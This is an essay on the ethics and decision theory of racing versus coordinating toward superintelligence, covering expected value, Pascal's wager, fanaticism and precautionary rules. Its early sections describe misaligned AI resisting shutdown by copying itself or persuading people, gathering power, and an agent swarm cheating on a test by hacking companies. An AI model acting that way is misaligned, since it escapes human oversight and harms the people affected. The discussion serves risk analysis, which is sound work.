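# Does any nonzero risk of extinction from misaligned superintelligence settle whether to race or coordinate?

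## The race to superintelligence and the argument from a nonzero risk

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that greatly exceeds human performance at almost all cognitive tasks. No such system exists yet, but several American companies are trying to build one, and some of their researchers believe it could kill every human being. Some people therefore argue that the rivals should coordinate instead of racing, because no prize for winning can justify a race that carries any chance of human extinction.

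An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. A company or country races when it develops AI as fast as possible to reach superintelligence before a rival. It coordinates when it agrees with rivals to slow, pause or jointly control development. Many authors write about a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) define AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They think superintelligence may follow soon afterwards, because AI systems that are good at AI research could build better successors, which could then build better ones still. Most of what follows therefore treats the race to AGI and the race to superintelligence as one.

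Comparing racing with coordinating also requires a way to weigh outcomes that may never happen. The usual method is to calculate expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) gives the example of a new AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive. Its expected death toll is 8,000, even though it will almost certainly kill nobody.

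### Who is racing

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, writes that the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI set out to build AGI, and that Meta and Microsoft now pursue much the same goal. He thinks the commercial motive is that a system able to do a whole job lets employers replace workers, whose wages make up a large part of a world economy of about $100 trillion a year. Governments have a further motive, the fear that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder dominate every rival. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's version of this view, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

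Whether China is in this race is much less clear. Rendall and colleagues do not see in China the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that American actors created and promoted almost all of the story that China is sprinting to superintelligence. The US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either. It has repeatedly loosened its export controls and allowed exports of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

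The dispute reached a wide audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, then called for pacing, which means developing AI slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and that the heads of OpenAI and xAI quickly agreed, while Trump resisted the calls for a slowdown.

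### How a misaligned system could kill everyone

The worry begins with how developers make these systems. An automated training process sets an AI model's hundreds of billions or even trillions of numerical weights. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains that no one can adjust those weights by hand to give the system a particular goal. Training rewards what a system does, whatever its reasons, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training but very different behaviour afterwards. Some of this already happens on a small scale. Smith mentions a swarm of AI agents that tried to cheat on a test by hacking various companies.

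A second idea is that more resources, more power and continued operation help with almost any goal, so a capable system with the wrong goal has a reason to gather resources and power and to prevent its own shutdown. In response to the common objection that someone could switch it off, Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligence could spread copies of itself through the internet or persuade people to leave it on.

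According to Scher and colleagues, the system might then cause extinction on purpose, for instance to stop people from building a competitor, or as a side effect of a project that leaves no room for human survival. Neither requires hatred, or even consciousness. Stephen Hawking compared it to engineers who have nothing against ants but flood an anthill for a hydroelectric scheme.

The risk from misaligned superintelligence is uncertain. Some philosophers expect a sufficiently intelligent being to arrive at sound moral values by itself. Others doubt that it would, or that it would act on them. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and concluded that it does not justify great confidence in either direction, whether that power-seeking by misaligned AI is a large existential risk or that it is no such risk at all. The argument from a nonzero risk can start from this uncertainty, because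 it requires only that the risk not be zero.

### The argument in four steps

Written out, it runs as follows.

1. Racing to superintelligence carries some chance of human extinction.
2. Extinction is worse than any other outcome by an unlimited margin.
3. Coordinating avoids that chance.
4. So coordinating is better than racing, whatever winning is worth.

Hardly anyone will dispute step 1, since very few things have a probability of exactly zero. But the argument also assumes that a chance of extinction must count in the decision however small it is. People do not live by that rule. They cross streets even though, as Häggström points out, crossing one has some nonzero chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe (he has in mind the wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914). He puts that chance above one in 10³⁰.

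The value of winning is irrelevant in step 4 only because of the words "by an unlimited margin" in step 2. If extinction is enormously but not unlimitedly bad, a large enough prize or a small enough probability of extinction will favour racing. Some people who might face the choice do not rank the outcomes as step 2 does. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind an adversary. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) describes utilitarians at AI companies who imagine a cosmos filled with blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about. He regards this as a danger, and most readers will agree, but step 2 is still a value judgement that its supporters have to defend,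 because not everyone shares it.

Step 3 assumes that coordinating lowers the risk of extinction and, as worded, that it reduces the risk to zero, which it probably does not. Scher and colleagues, who want an international halt, estimate that an American pause alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pact between the United States and China without worldwide enforcement might hold for a couple of years before the next developer caught up. Rendall and colleagues add that in the long run better algorithms are likely to let people build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. Coordinating therefore leaves a residual risk, the chance of extinction that remains even if rivals coordinate. The choice depends on the risk difference, which is the probability of extinction under racing minus the probability under coordinating. Suppose, for illustration,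 that racing carries a 10% chance of extinction and coordinating a 4% chance. Only the difference of six percentage points then supports coordinating, and a proponent of the argument still has to address the remaining 4% risk.

Step 4 also needs coordination to be available, or its conclusion cannot guide anybody. A government can decide how fast its own laboratories work but not how fast a rival's do, so it cannot coordinate alone. It can only offer to coordinate, or hold back and hope the rival does the same. Aguirre writes that whenever someone proposes caution, others object that "they" will rush ahead, where "they" means China to an American and America to a Chinese listener. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and they build the whole design around verification because the parties would not trust one another.

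### The strict claim and the moderate claim

The claim that the risk of extinction rules out racing can be strict, meaning that any nonzero chance is enough, or moderate, meaning that the chance we face is large enough. If the strict claim were true, nobody would need to know whether Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%, which Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports, is anywhere near correct to decide whether to race. Defending the moderate claim requires an estimate of the probability and a view about how much is too much.

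Nearly all published writers stop short of claiming that any nonzero risk of extinction settles the question. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited living scientists, comes closest. In remarks printed by Fortune, he said that catastrophes such as extinction are so bad that even a 1% chance of them is "not acceptable". But 1% is a specific probability, 10²⁸ times as large as the one Häggström gives as an example of a chance to ignore. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio asks readers to take even a small probability seriously because the impact could be so large. Readers can do that and still weigh the risk against other things.

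Other texts argue from a specific probability or draw a weaker conclusion. Scher and colleagues write that a "10% chance of extinction is unacceptable" and appeal to consistency, since the nuclear industry takes stringent measures against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. In *The Problem*, the research leadership of their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the chance of extinction much higher, at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond soon and aggressively. At that level, one hardly needs an unusual decision rule to conclude that building superintelligence is a mistake. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* starts from a much weaker premise, at least a 1% chance that superintelligence arrives within five years, and concludes only that people should not neglect the danger. The Center for AI Safety's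 one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which hundreds of experts signed in 2023, calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, not above everything else.

Häggström is a critic of the AI companies, but he rejects the strict claim that any nonzero risk settles the question. He writes that if a new model had a probability of 10⁻³⁰ of ending civilization, it would hardly be worth worrying about. He argues for restraint with the example of a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing you and the two closest members of your family. You would refuse because the risk is too large for such a small gain, even if the loss is not infinite. Häggström declines to name the exact risk he would tolerate from AI, but says it is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the present danger,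 which he judges to be in the double digits of per cent.

So the strict claim has few careful defenders, and none of these writers is among them. The closest phrase in the public debate is "suicide race", which sounds like the same idea. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, used it against the commission's Manhattan Project proposal, writing that "An AGI race is a suicide race" in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024). He later said at a conference that whoever gets AGI first will lose control of it and ruin things for everyone, according to Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI*.

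Aguirre gives the phrase its fullest defence. He sees four ways the race could end: agreement or outside force stops it, one party wins and prevents the others from continuing, the racers destroy each other's capacity to race, or several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time. He thinks a single winner is close to a fantasy, because nuclear-armed states would see a rival's approaching victory as a threat to their existence and would try to seize or destroy the technology first. If several reach superintelligence together, the race ends in loss of control to the machines or in war among the powers that still control theirs. That leaves stopping the race, for which Aguirre finds a precedent late in the Cold War. Once the two superpowers understood that nuclear winter would make even an unanswered attack disastrous for the attacker, they agreed to substantial arms reductions.

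Aguirre's argument differs from the one in four steps because it claims that the race has no prize, rather than a prize too small to justify the risk. His reasoning should persuade even a leader who cares only about national power, and it doesn't assume an unlimited loss. But it requires a confident forecast, whereas the strict claim required only that extinction be possible. Aguirre allows that developers might conceivably make AGI completely obedient, though he adds that nobody knows how. A government that thinks it has a one-in-three chance of controlling the technology and surviving its rivals' reaction faces a terrible gamble, but one it could win, so it would have to weigh probabilities again.

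### The case for racing

People who favour racing usually accept that extinction matters, but they think a rival would build superintelligence anyway and that the rival's victory would be intolerable. If the United States stops and China does not, a Chinese system could still be misaligned and cause extinction. It could also obey its makers, which would give a hostile government control of the most powerful technology in history. On this view, stopping removes neither danger, and the more careful party loses whatever influence it had.

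Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of the argument for racing in June 2024. He feared that superintelligence could sustain totalitarian rule indefinitely, a fear that Rendall and colleagues call reasonable. He also argued that a healthy lead makes alignment easier, because the leader can give up some of it to spend extra time on safety at the most dangerous moment, and can then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject racing in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), but first they collect further reasons for it. One is that aligned AGI would bring great benefits, which are better to have sooner. Another is that if progress in alignment depends on studying the most advanced models, slowing those models also slows safety research.

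An advocate of racing can therefore accept the first two steps of the argument and still resist the last two. If a careful leader would make extinction less likely than a careless one, the strict claim that no prize can outweigh any added chance of extinction would even require racing.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the lead would work as Aschenbrenner hopes. China might start a preventive war before the United States built superintelligence, and an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. The plan also depends on a government that wants to use its lead for safety, and they find that the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment. Their most important objection is to the premise that China will build superintelligence anyway. If China is not already determined to race, American talk of a race may persuade it to start. Smith accepts that a slowdown has to involve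 both countries, and thinks its advocates have so far put too little effort into frightening China.

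## Expected value when extinction counts as an infinite loss

For the strict claim to hold, a minute chance of extinction has to outweigh any prize for winning. Expected value gives that result if extinction counts as an infinite loss. Let p be the probability that racing ends in extinction, W the value of a race that ends well, and L the size of the loss if everybody dies. The expected value of racing is

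(1 − p) × W − p × L

Suppose W is 1,000 and p is one in a million. If L is a million, the risk subtracts only 1 from a value of about 1,000 and racing looks like a good bet, but if L is a trillion, the risk subtracts a million and racing looks terrible. As long as L is finite, a large enough prize or a small enough risk could still make racing worthwhile. If L is infinite, neither can, because any positive number times infinity is infinity. Racing then has an expected value of minus infinity whether p is one in ten or one in 10³⁰, and no finite prize raises it. If coordinating carries no risk of extinction at all, its expected value is finite, so it is better than racing however low that value is.

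### The parallel with Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal used the same arithmetic in the seventeenth century to argue that people who doubt God's existence should try to believe anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* gives the usual reconstruction, in which believing brings an infinite reward if God exists and every other outcome has a finite value. If p is the probability that God exists, the expected value of believing is p × ∞ plus a finite amount, which is infinite for any p above zero. The expected value of not believing is finite, so believing is the better choice however small p is, as long as it isn't zero. The argument about racing replaces the infinite reward with an infinite loss.

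People applied this reasoning to technology long before the current AI race. In 1978, Stephen Stich criticized the argument that all recombinant DNA research should be banned if there was "even the smallest possibility" that it would create a killer bacterium. In 1985, the philosopher Anthony Kenny suggested that nuclear Armageddon has negative infinite utility, where utility is a number for how much someone values an outcome.

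The premise that the probability is above zero is easier to accept for extinction from AI than for God's existence. A strict atheist can give God's existence a probability of zero, for instance by arguing that an all-powerful and perfectly good being is a contradiction, and Pascal's wager then doesn't apply. Nobody has found a similar contradiction in the idea of a superintelligence that kills everyone.

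### When every option carries some risk

The calculation favoured coordinating only because it assumed that coordinating carried no risk of extinction. A real agreement would probably leave some risk. With the earlier figures of 10% for racing and 4% for coordinating, both options have an expected value of minus infinity, because any nonzero percentage of an infinite loss is infinite. Subtracting one from the other does not help, since infinity minus infinity is undefined. The calculation therefore cannot rank the two options, although anyone who thought extinction the worst possible outcome would surely prefer the 4% risk.

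Pascal's wager has the same defect. Richard Jeffrey compared an act that gives a 99% chance of heaven with one that gives a 1% chance, and noted that their expected values are equal. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, develops the point with someone who tosses a fair coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. This gives half a chance of an infinite expected value, and half of infinity is infinity, so the coin toss has the same expected value as wagering for God outright. The same is true of a plan to wager for God only if a lottery ticket wins. Decision theorists call such plans mixed strategies, and Pascal's premises give no reason to prefer wagering for God outright to any of them.

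Now suppose a government tosses a coin, races if it lands heads and coordinates if it lands tails. The table shows what happens if coordinating carries no risk of extinction, and what happens if it leaves a 4% risk.

| Option | Chance of extinction if coordinating is safe | Expected value | Chance of extinction with residual risk | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 10% | −∞ | 10% | −∞ |
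| Toss a coin | 5% | −∞ | 7% | −∞ |
| Coordinate | 0% | finite | 4% | −∞ |

If coordinating is safe, the coin toss ties with racing even though it halves the chance of extinction, but coordinating outright still ranks first. Mixed strategies here tie with the worst option, rather than with the best as in Pascal's case, so a coin toss alone does not refute the argument against racing. Hájek also argues that whatever people do, they have some chance of ending up wagering for God, so every action is in effect a mixed strategy. Likewise, a government that sincerely signs a treaty may break it later or lose power to a party that wants to race. Since no government can coordinate with certainty, the right-hand side of the table is the realistic one, and every option there ties, including racing with no precautions.

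According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bradley Monton defends Pascal against the coin-toss objection by arguing that a person whose coin lands tails faces the same choice again, should toss again, and so will sooner or later wager for God. This defense doesn't help the argument about racing, because a government that faces residual risk has no infinitely better option to keep tossing for, and a race might leave nobody alive to toss again.

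People who doubt that extinction is an infinite loss may face the same problem. If they give any probability to the loss being infinite, they have to multiply that probability by infinity, and all their options again have the same expected value. The encyclopedia calls a similar result about Pascal's wager "Pascal's Revenge".

### Comparing the probabilities instead

An obvious repair is to compare the probabilities of extinction directly and choose the lowest. George Schlesinger proposed the equivalent for the wager, choosing the act with the best chance of the prize whenever the expected values are infinite. Hájek builds this idea into the values by giving each option two numbers, one for the chance of salvation and one for the expected amount of worldly good. The second number matters only if two options have the same chance of salvation, just as the second letters of two words affect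 their order in a dictionary only if the first letters match. In the decision about racing, the first number is the chance of extinction, and lower is better. Coordinating at 4% then beats the coin toss at 7%, which beats racing at 10%, however much winning is worth.

Another option is to keep the infinity but use the mathematician John Conway's surreal numbers, as Hájek does. In this system, half of an infinite number is smaller than the whole. If extinction is a loss of ω, an infinite number, then a 10% risk is an expected loss of 0.10ω and a 4% risk is an expected loss of 0.04ω. The difference of 0.06ω is still greater than any finite benefit.

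Both versions amount to lexical priority, a ranking in which one aim comes first and the others only break ties. The infinity now serves only to exclude every other consideration. The option with the lower risk of extinction wins, whether the difference is six percentage points, as it is here, or one in a trillion.

A nonzero risk of extinction from racing cannot settle the question by itself, because coordinating also carries a nonzero risk. The strict claim must instead be that any nonzero reduction in the risk settles the question. To apply that claim, a government must first find out which option is safer.

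### Extinction from other causes and other infinite stakes

The best-known objection to Pascal's wager is that many different gods might exist. Denis Diderot remarked in 1746 that an imam could reason the same way, so the argument supports several religions that exclude one another. The argument about extinction has a similar weakness, because after a halt humanity could still die out in an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war or an asteroid strike that an aligned superintelligence might have prevented. If extinction is an infinite loss, it is infinite whatever the cause, so a halt would have an expected value of minus infinity even if it removed every danger from AI.

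Lexical priority can handle this, but only if we add up the risks of extinction from all causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing carries a 10% chance of extinction from AI and a 1% chance from everything else, while coordinating carries chances of 4% and 8%. Racing then has the lower total risk, 11% compared with 12%, even though coordinating more than halves the risk from AI. If the risk from other causes under coordination were 3% instead of 8%, coordinating would have the lower total, 7% compared with 11%. The answer depends partly on how long the halt lasts and how much protection superintelligence would give, which are questions about pandemics and politics as much as about AI.

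Other outcomes may be infinite too. Endless suffering is at least as plausible an infinite loss as extinction, and winning might bring infinite gains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, a rival to Pascal's God need not be a god, since "supreme pleasure machines" could also provide infinite utility. Hendrycks describes utilitarians who hope for something similar, a cosmos full of blissful AIs. If such a cosmos would be infinitely good, racing carries some chance of an infinite gain and some chance of an infinite loss, so its expected value is undefined.

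A defender of the strict claim could rank these outcomes and put extinction first. But Hájek observes that anyone who can add a second kind of value that outranks the first can add a third that outranks both. This is a problem for Pascal, who thought that nothing could be better than salvation. People who think extinction is infinitely worse than everything else have the same problem, because they need a moral argument that no outcome could be worse still, and the mathematics does not supply one.

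### A reduction of one in a trillion

Lexical priority also demands enormous sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. Suppose a treaty is already in force, and its inspectors propose an extra safeguard that would lower the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. It would cost $100 trillion, about a year's output of the world economy. With eight billion people alive, the safeguard would save an expected 0.008 lives, at a price of $12.5 quadrillion per life. (Counting future generations would raise the benefit, but it would remain finite unless their value is infinite.) Lexical priority would require buying the safeguard, and buying another the next year for another trillionth. The resulting famine would count only as a tie-breaker between options with the same extinction risk.

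A defender can reply that the money would buy a larger reduction in risk elsewhere, perhaps in defences against pandemics, and that a starving civilization is not safe. Both points are fair, and they make the rule less wasteful in practice than it looks. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, consider a similar defence of people who put infinite payoffs before everything else. Such people might still do mostly sensible things, because a flourishing civilization is probably in the best position to achieve an infinite payoff if one is possible. But their reasons would be strange. Their main reason not to smoke might be that a longer life gives them more chance of seeing somebody discover how to make life infinitely good, and the awfulness of lung cancer would be a minor consideration.

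The defence also fails in some cases. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain that no infinite payoff is possible. If they still put infinite payoffs first, they would probably devote nearly all their resources to searching for one and almost none to building a utopia, for as long as they had any doubt. A civilization that gave lexical priority to its own survival would act in much the same way, because its chance of extinction would never reach exactly zero.

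### Pascal's mugging

The difficulty remains when the stakes are finite. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun, so he asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to pay him back many times over. Pascal refuses because he thinks the mugger is less likely to keep a larger promise. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers extra days of happy life. Pascal values each extra day as much as the last, without limit, and puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. The ten livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. The expected return is 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

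Every number in this story is finite. According to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named the problem, had his mugger threaten to kill an astronomical number of people. That threat is closer to the argument about extinction. *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again* involves no magic. In it, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint, and the case for buying it rests on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action could affect humanity's fate.

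### Fanaticism and the price of avoiding it

Most people think Pascal should have kept his wallet in "Pascal's Mugging," but it is hard to explain why without rejecting something else that seems obvious. His mistake, if he made one, was to accept fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough gain or loss outweighs any moderate gain or loss that is certain.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving ten years. He keeps offering trades that multiply the years by ten and lower the probability by about 0.1%, so each one looks like an improvement. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working, and dies that night.

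One response is to accept the final ticket, which is fanaticism (Beckstead and Thomas call it recklessness). Another, which they call timidity, is to refuse one of the trades, however large the prize. The third is to deny that a series of improvements must end in something better than the start.

Fanaticism leads to its own paradoxes. Consider a gamble that pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on forever. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite, even though the gamble always pays a finite amount. Whatever it paid, its owner would rather have a new gamble. Beckstead and Thomas show that every fanatical theory implies that some gambles are better than each of their possible results, unless the theory gives up another principle that is even harder to deny.

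Timidity also has drawbacks, which Beckstead and Thomas think are especially serious for losses. A person who is timid about suffering will sometimes choose vastly more suffering to make it very slightly less likely. Staying neutral may not be possible either, because people who average over rival theories of value as they average over outcomes become fanatical if they give any credence to a fanatical theory. They can avoid this by acting on only the theory they find most credible.

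Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts the fanatical answer and admits how bad it looks. In one example, $2,000 can go either to malaria nets, which would certainly save one life, or to research into computing with an exotic form of matter, which has perhaps a 1-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. A fanatic funds the research, even though someone will die as a result and the research will almost certainly achieve nothing. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. For example, jurors convict as readily on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance.

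His main argument is that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse. Suppose fanaticism is false, and some sure gain is at least as good as a one-in-a-trillion chance of any prize, however large. If the long shot can still beat a smaller sure gain, then multiplying all the values by the same factor can change which option is better, even though the structure of the choice is the same. If the long shot cannot beat any sure gain, then somewhere between certainty and one in a trillion there is a tiny drop in probability that no increase in the prize can make up for.

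Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism may have to base their decisions partly on facts about ancient Egypt. If value has an upper limit, for instance, then the happier the Egyptians were, the closer the world already is to that limit and the less value anyone can add today. A government that reasoned this way might need to know how happy the Egyptians were before it could decide whether to race.

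Even if Wilkinson is right, the strict claim does not follow. A fanatic believes that for any gain and any probability, however small, some loss is large enough to outweigh the gain at that probability. The strict claim is that one particular loss, human extinction, outweighs every gain at every probability. If extinction is an enormous but finite loss, a fanatic can still agree with Häggström that a chance of 10⁻³⁰ is hardly worth worrying about. Fanaticism supports the strict claim only if extinction is infinitely bad, and Wilkinson's arguments don't show that it is.

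### Ignoring negligible probabilities

A simpler proposal is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in a 1714 letter, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have revived it. Smith argues that nobody can calculate with unlimited precision, so any practical rule has to tolerate small errors, such as treating a tiny probability as zero. Monton argues that maximizing expected value works well over a very large number of repeated choices, but nobody lives long enough to expect to win a one-in-a-quadrillion bet. A threshold of one in a billion would remove the case for paying Pascal's mugger and for the $100 trillion safeguard, and the strict claim would fail too.

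It is unclear what the threshold should apply to. A 1% risk of extinction is made up of many specific possibilities, such as a particular system killing everyone by a particular method on a particular day. If each falls below the threshold, a person who ignores them one by one ignores the whole 1%. Beckstead and Thomas raise the same problem about years of happy life. They suggest grouping outcomes by how good they are, and setting aside the very best or the very worst only when the whole group is improbable enough. But with a threshold of one in a billion, a chance of extinction slightly above it would count in full and a chance slightly below it would count for almost nothing, so a trivial change in the risk could reverse a decision with enormous stakes.

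Small risks also add up. A thousand releases of new AI models, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, carry a combined chance of about one in a thousand. A company that considered each release separately and ignored its risk would never account for the total.

Wilkinson objects that Smith's argument would justify ignoring any probability. If practical rules must tolerate small errors, then a rule that lets people ignore a probability of one in a billion must also let them ignore two in a billion, then three, and so on. Smith seems to prefer a threshold that varies with the choice, which avoids this result but does not rule out fanaticism. Against Monton, Wilkinson argues that moral decisions differ from personal ones because countless people make them, so their long shots can average out. Extinction fits neither description well, because many people's decisions affect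 its probability, but it can happen only once and no later success could make up for it.

### Whether the risk from AI is a mugging

Many people who worry about AI would reply that none of this applies to them. Pascal gave the mugger one chance in 10 quadrillion, whereas many estimates of the risk from AI are 1% or more, such as Hinton's 10% to 20%. Most people don't think it fanatical to wear a seatbelt, although the chance of a serious crash on any one journey is far below 1%. *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* (Kokotajlo, 2018) uses this kind of comparison to defend projects that aim to improve the long-term future. Kokotajlo finds it hard to think of a view that undermines the case for these projects without also undermining the case for seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors.

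This is a good reply to the charge of mugging, but it depends on how much a particular decision would lower the risk, which a high estimate of the total risk doesn't establish. Even if the chance of extinction is 10%, a six-month American pause might reduce it by much less than one percentage point. But a reduction of a hundredth of a percentage point would still be a trillion times as large as the probability Pascal assigned to the mugger's claim.

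Anyone who replies that the probability amounts to whole percentages has also given up the strict claim and is defending the moderate one. That reply depends on the size of the probability, which implies that a small enough probability might not justify the sacrifice. Kokotajlo himself calls it naive to say that reducing the risk of extinction should come before everything else even if the probability of preventing extinction is one in a quadrillion.

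## Precautionary rules that put avoiding extinction first

In 1942, the physicists planning the atomic bomb had to weigh a possible end of the world against a possible Nazi victory. J. Robert Oppenheimer warned Arthur Compton, who ran one of the project's main laboratories, that the heat of a nuclear explosion might fuse the hydrogen in the oceans or the nitrogen in the air. The reaction might then spread around the planet. According to Nautilus, Compton later told the novelist Pearl Buck that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

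Compton gave extinction enormous weight but still accepted a nonzero risk of it. Buck published the conversation in The American Weekly in 1959, as Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* recounts. In her account, Compton had decided to stop if the chance of global catastrophe proved greater than three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower.

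The figure is doubtful. Fusion can spread through the air only if it releases energy faster than the hot air radiates it away, and Emil Konopinski and his colleagues calculated that the losses would be greater. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds no estimate of the probability in their report and no basis for deriving one, though they mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way. In 2000, Kent asked Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the project, about the figure. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Bethe had also told a Senate committee that atomic bombs seemed extremely unlikely to ignite the air or the sea, as Time reported. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), Enrico Fermi jokingly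 took bets, hours before the first test, on whether it would destroy the world.

Kent still thinks Compton probably did say he would accept a three-in-a-million risk, and meant it, because Compton never corrected an article that made him look as if he had gambled with humanity. About 2.3 billion people were alive at the time, so that risk meant about 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than the Second World War caused on an average day. Kent would set a much lower limit for a peacetime physics experiment. He derives it from British policy on radioactive waste, which in effect rules out a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people. Scaled up to the world's population, that limit becomes 10⁻¹⁵ per year, or 10⁻²² if future generations count. Kent accepts that large benefits might justify a higher risk, but he says scientists should then argue that the risk is worth taking rather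 than call it negligible.

The designers of the atomic bomb could use well-established physics to check their fear that it might ignite the atmosphere. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for superintelligence, which is one reason some people look for a rule that does not need a probability.

### A stake that nobody may gamble with

In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), the journalist Jonathan Schell argued that people have no right to gamble with extinction. Scientists could not say whether a nuclear war would kill everyone, but Schell thought the moral question did not depend on the answer. He reasoned that the stake is infinite, that a fraction of infinity is still infinite, and that humanity would get no second chance if it lost. He concluded that people should treat the possibility of extinction as if it were a certainty.

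Schell's argument has the same weakness as other arguments from infinite losses, because disarmament also leaves some chance of extinction. People would still know how to build nuclear weapons, and a country could rearm in secret. Nelson (2024) shows that infinite consequences favour disarmament only if disarming is itself safe enough. The condition has the form

a > d + w × t

where a is the rate of nuclear catastrophes if countries keep their weapons, d is the rate after they disarm, t is the chance that the act of disarming sets off a catastrophe, and w is the weight given to that chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 1% a year, d is 0.2% a year and t is 10%. If w is 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.7% and disarming is better. If w is 0.1, it is 1.2% and keeping the weapons is better.

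The transition to an agreement on AI would also be dangerous. A country that feared losing the race might attack before the agreement took effect, or hurry to finish a system while it still could.

The philosopher Hans Jonas reached a conclusion like Schell's without using infinity. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that nobody may ever stake the existence of humanity as a whole. He accepted that a leader may sometimes risk a nation's future to prevent a terrible evil. But he held that humanity has a duty to continue existing, and that no one can get future people's consent to a gamble that might prevent them from being born.

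Residual risk is less of a problem for Jonas than for Schell, because Jonas forbids a kind of act, staking humanity's existence, whereas Schell compares stakes. A government that signs a treaty in good faith has not committed that act, even if another country later breaks the treaty. But if a careful government drops out of the race to obey Jonas's rule and a careless one wins, everybody may die even though the careful government did nothing the rule forbids. Someone who cares mainly about preventing extinction will find that hard to accept.

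Jonas also recommended a "heuristic of fear", giving more weight to pessimistic forecasts than to optimistic ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports the objection that always discounting the evidence on one side distorts people's beliefs. Defenders reply that regulators need to prevent harm more than they need to discover the truth, so they can act on a warning without believing it. This reply is reasonable for a suspected poison, but an AI race raises fears that support both coordinating and racing. Someone who always prefers the more pessimistic forecast will expect AI to escape control, and will also expect China to be rushing to build it.

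### Choosing the least bad worst case

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. To use it, a government has to rank the possible outcomes but doesn't need to know how likely they are. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the drawback with two options. Option A gives 7 in the first scenario and 6 in the second, while option B gives 15 and 5. Maximin favours A because its worst result is 6 and B's is 5. If the first scenario had a 99% chance of happening, A would have an expected value of 6.99 and B 14.9, so following maximin would be absurd.

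If coordinating could never lead to extinction, maximin would favour it over racing, however small the risk from racing and however large the potential benefits. But if coordinating also carries any risk of extinction, then extinction is the worst outcome of both options, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower use of maximin in 2006, drawing on conditions John Rawls had proposed. He would apply the rule only if nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, the decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum it guarantees, the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic.

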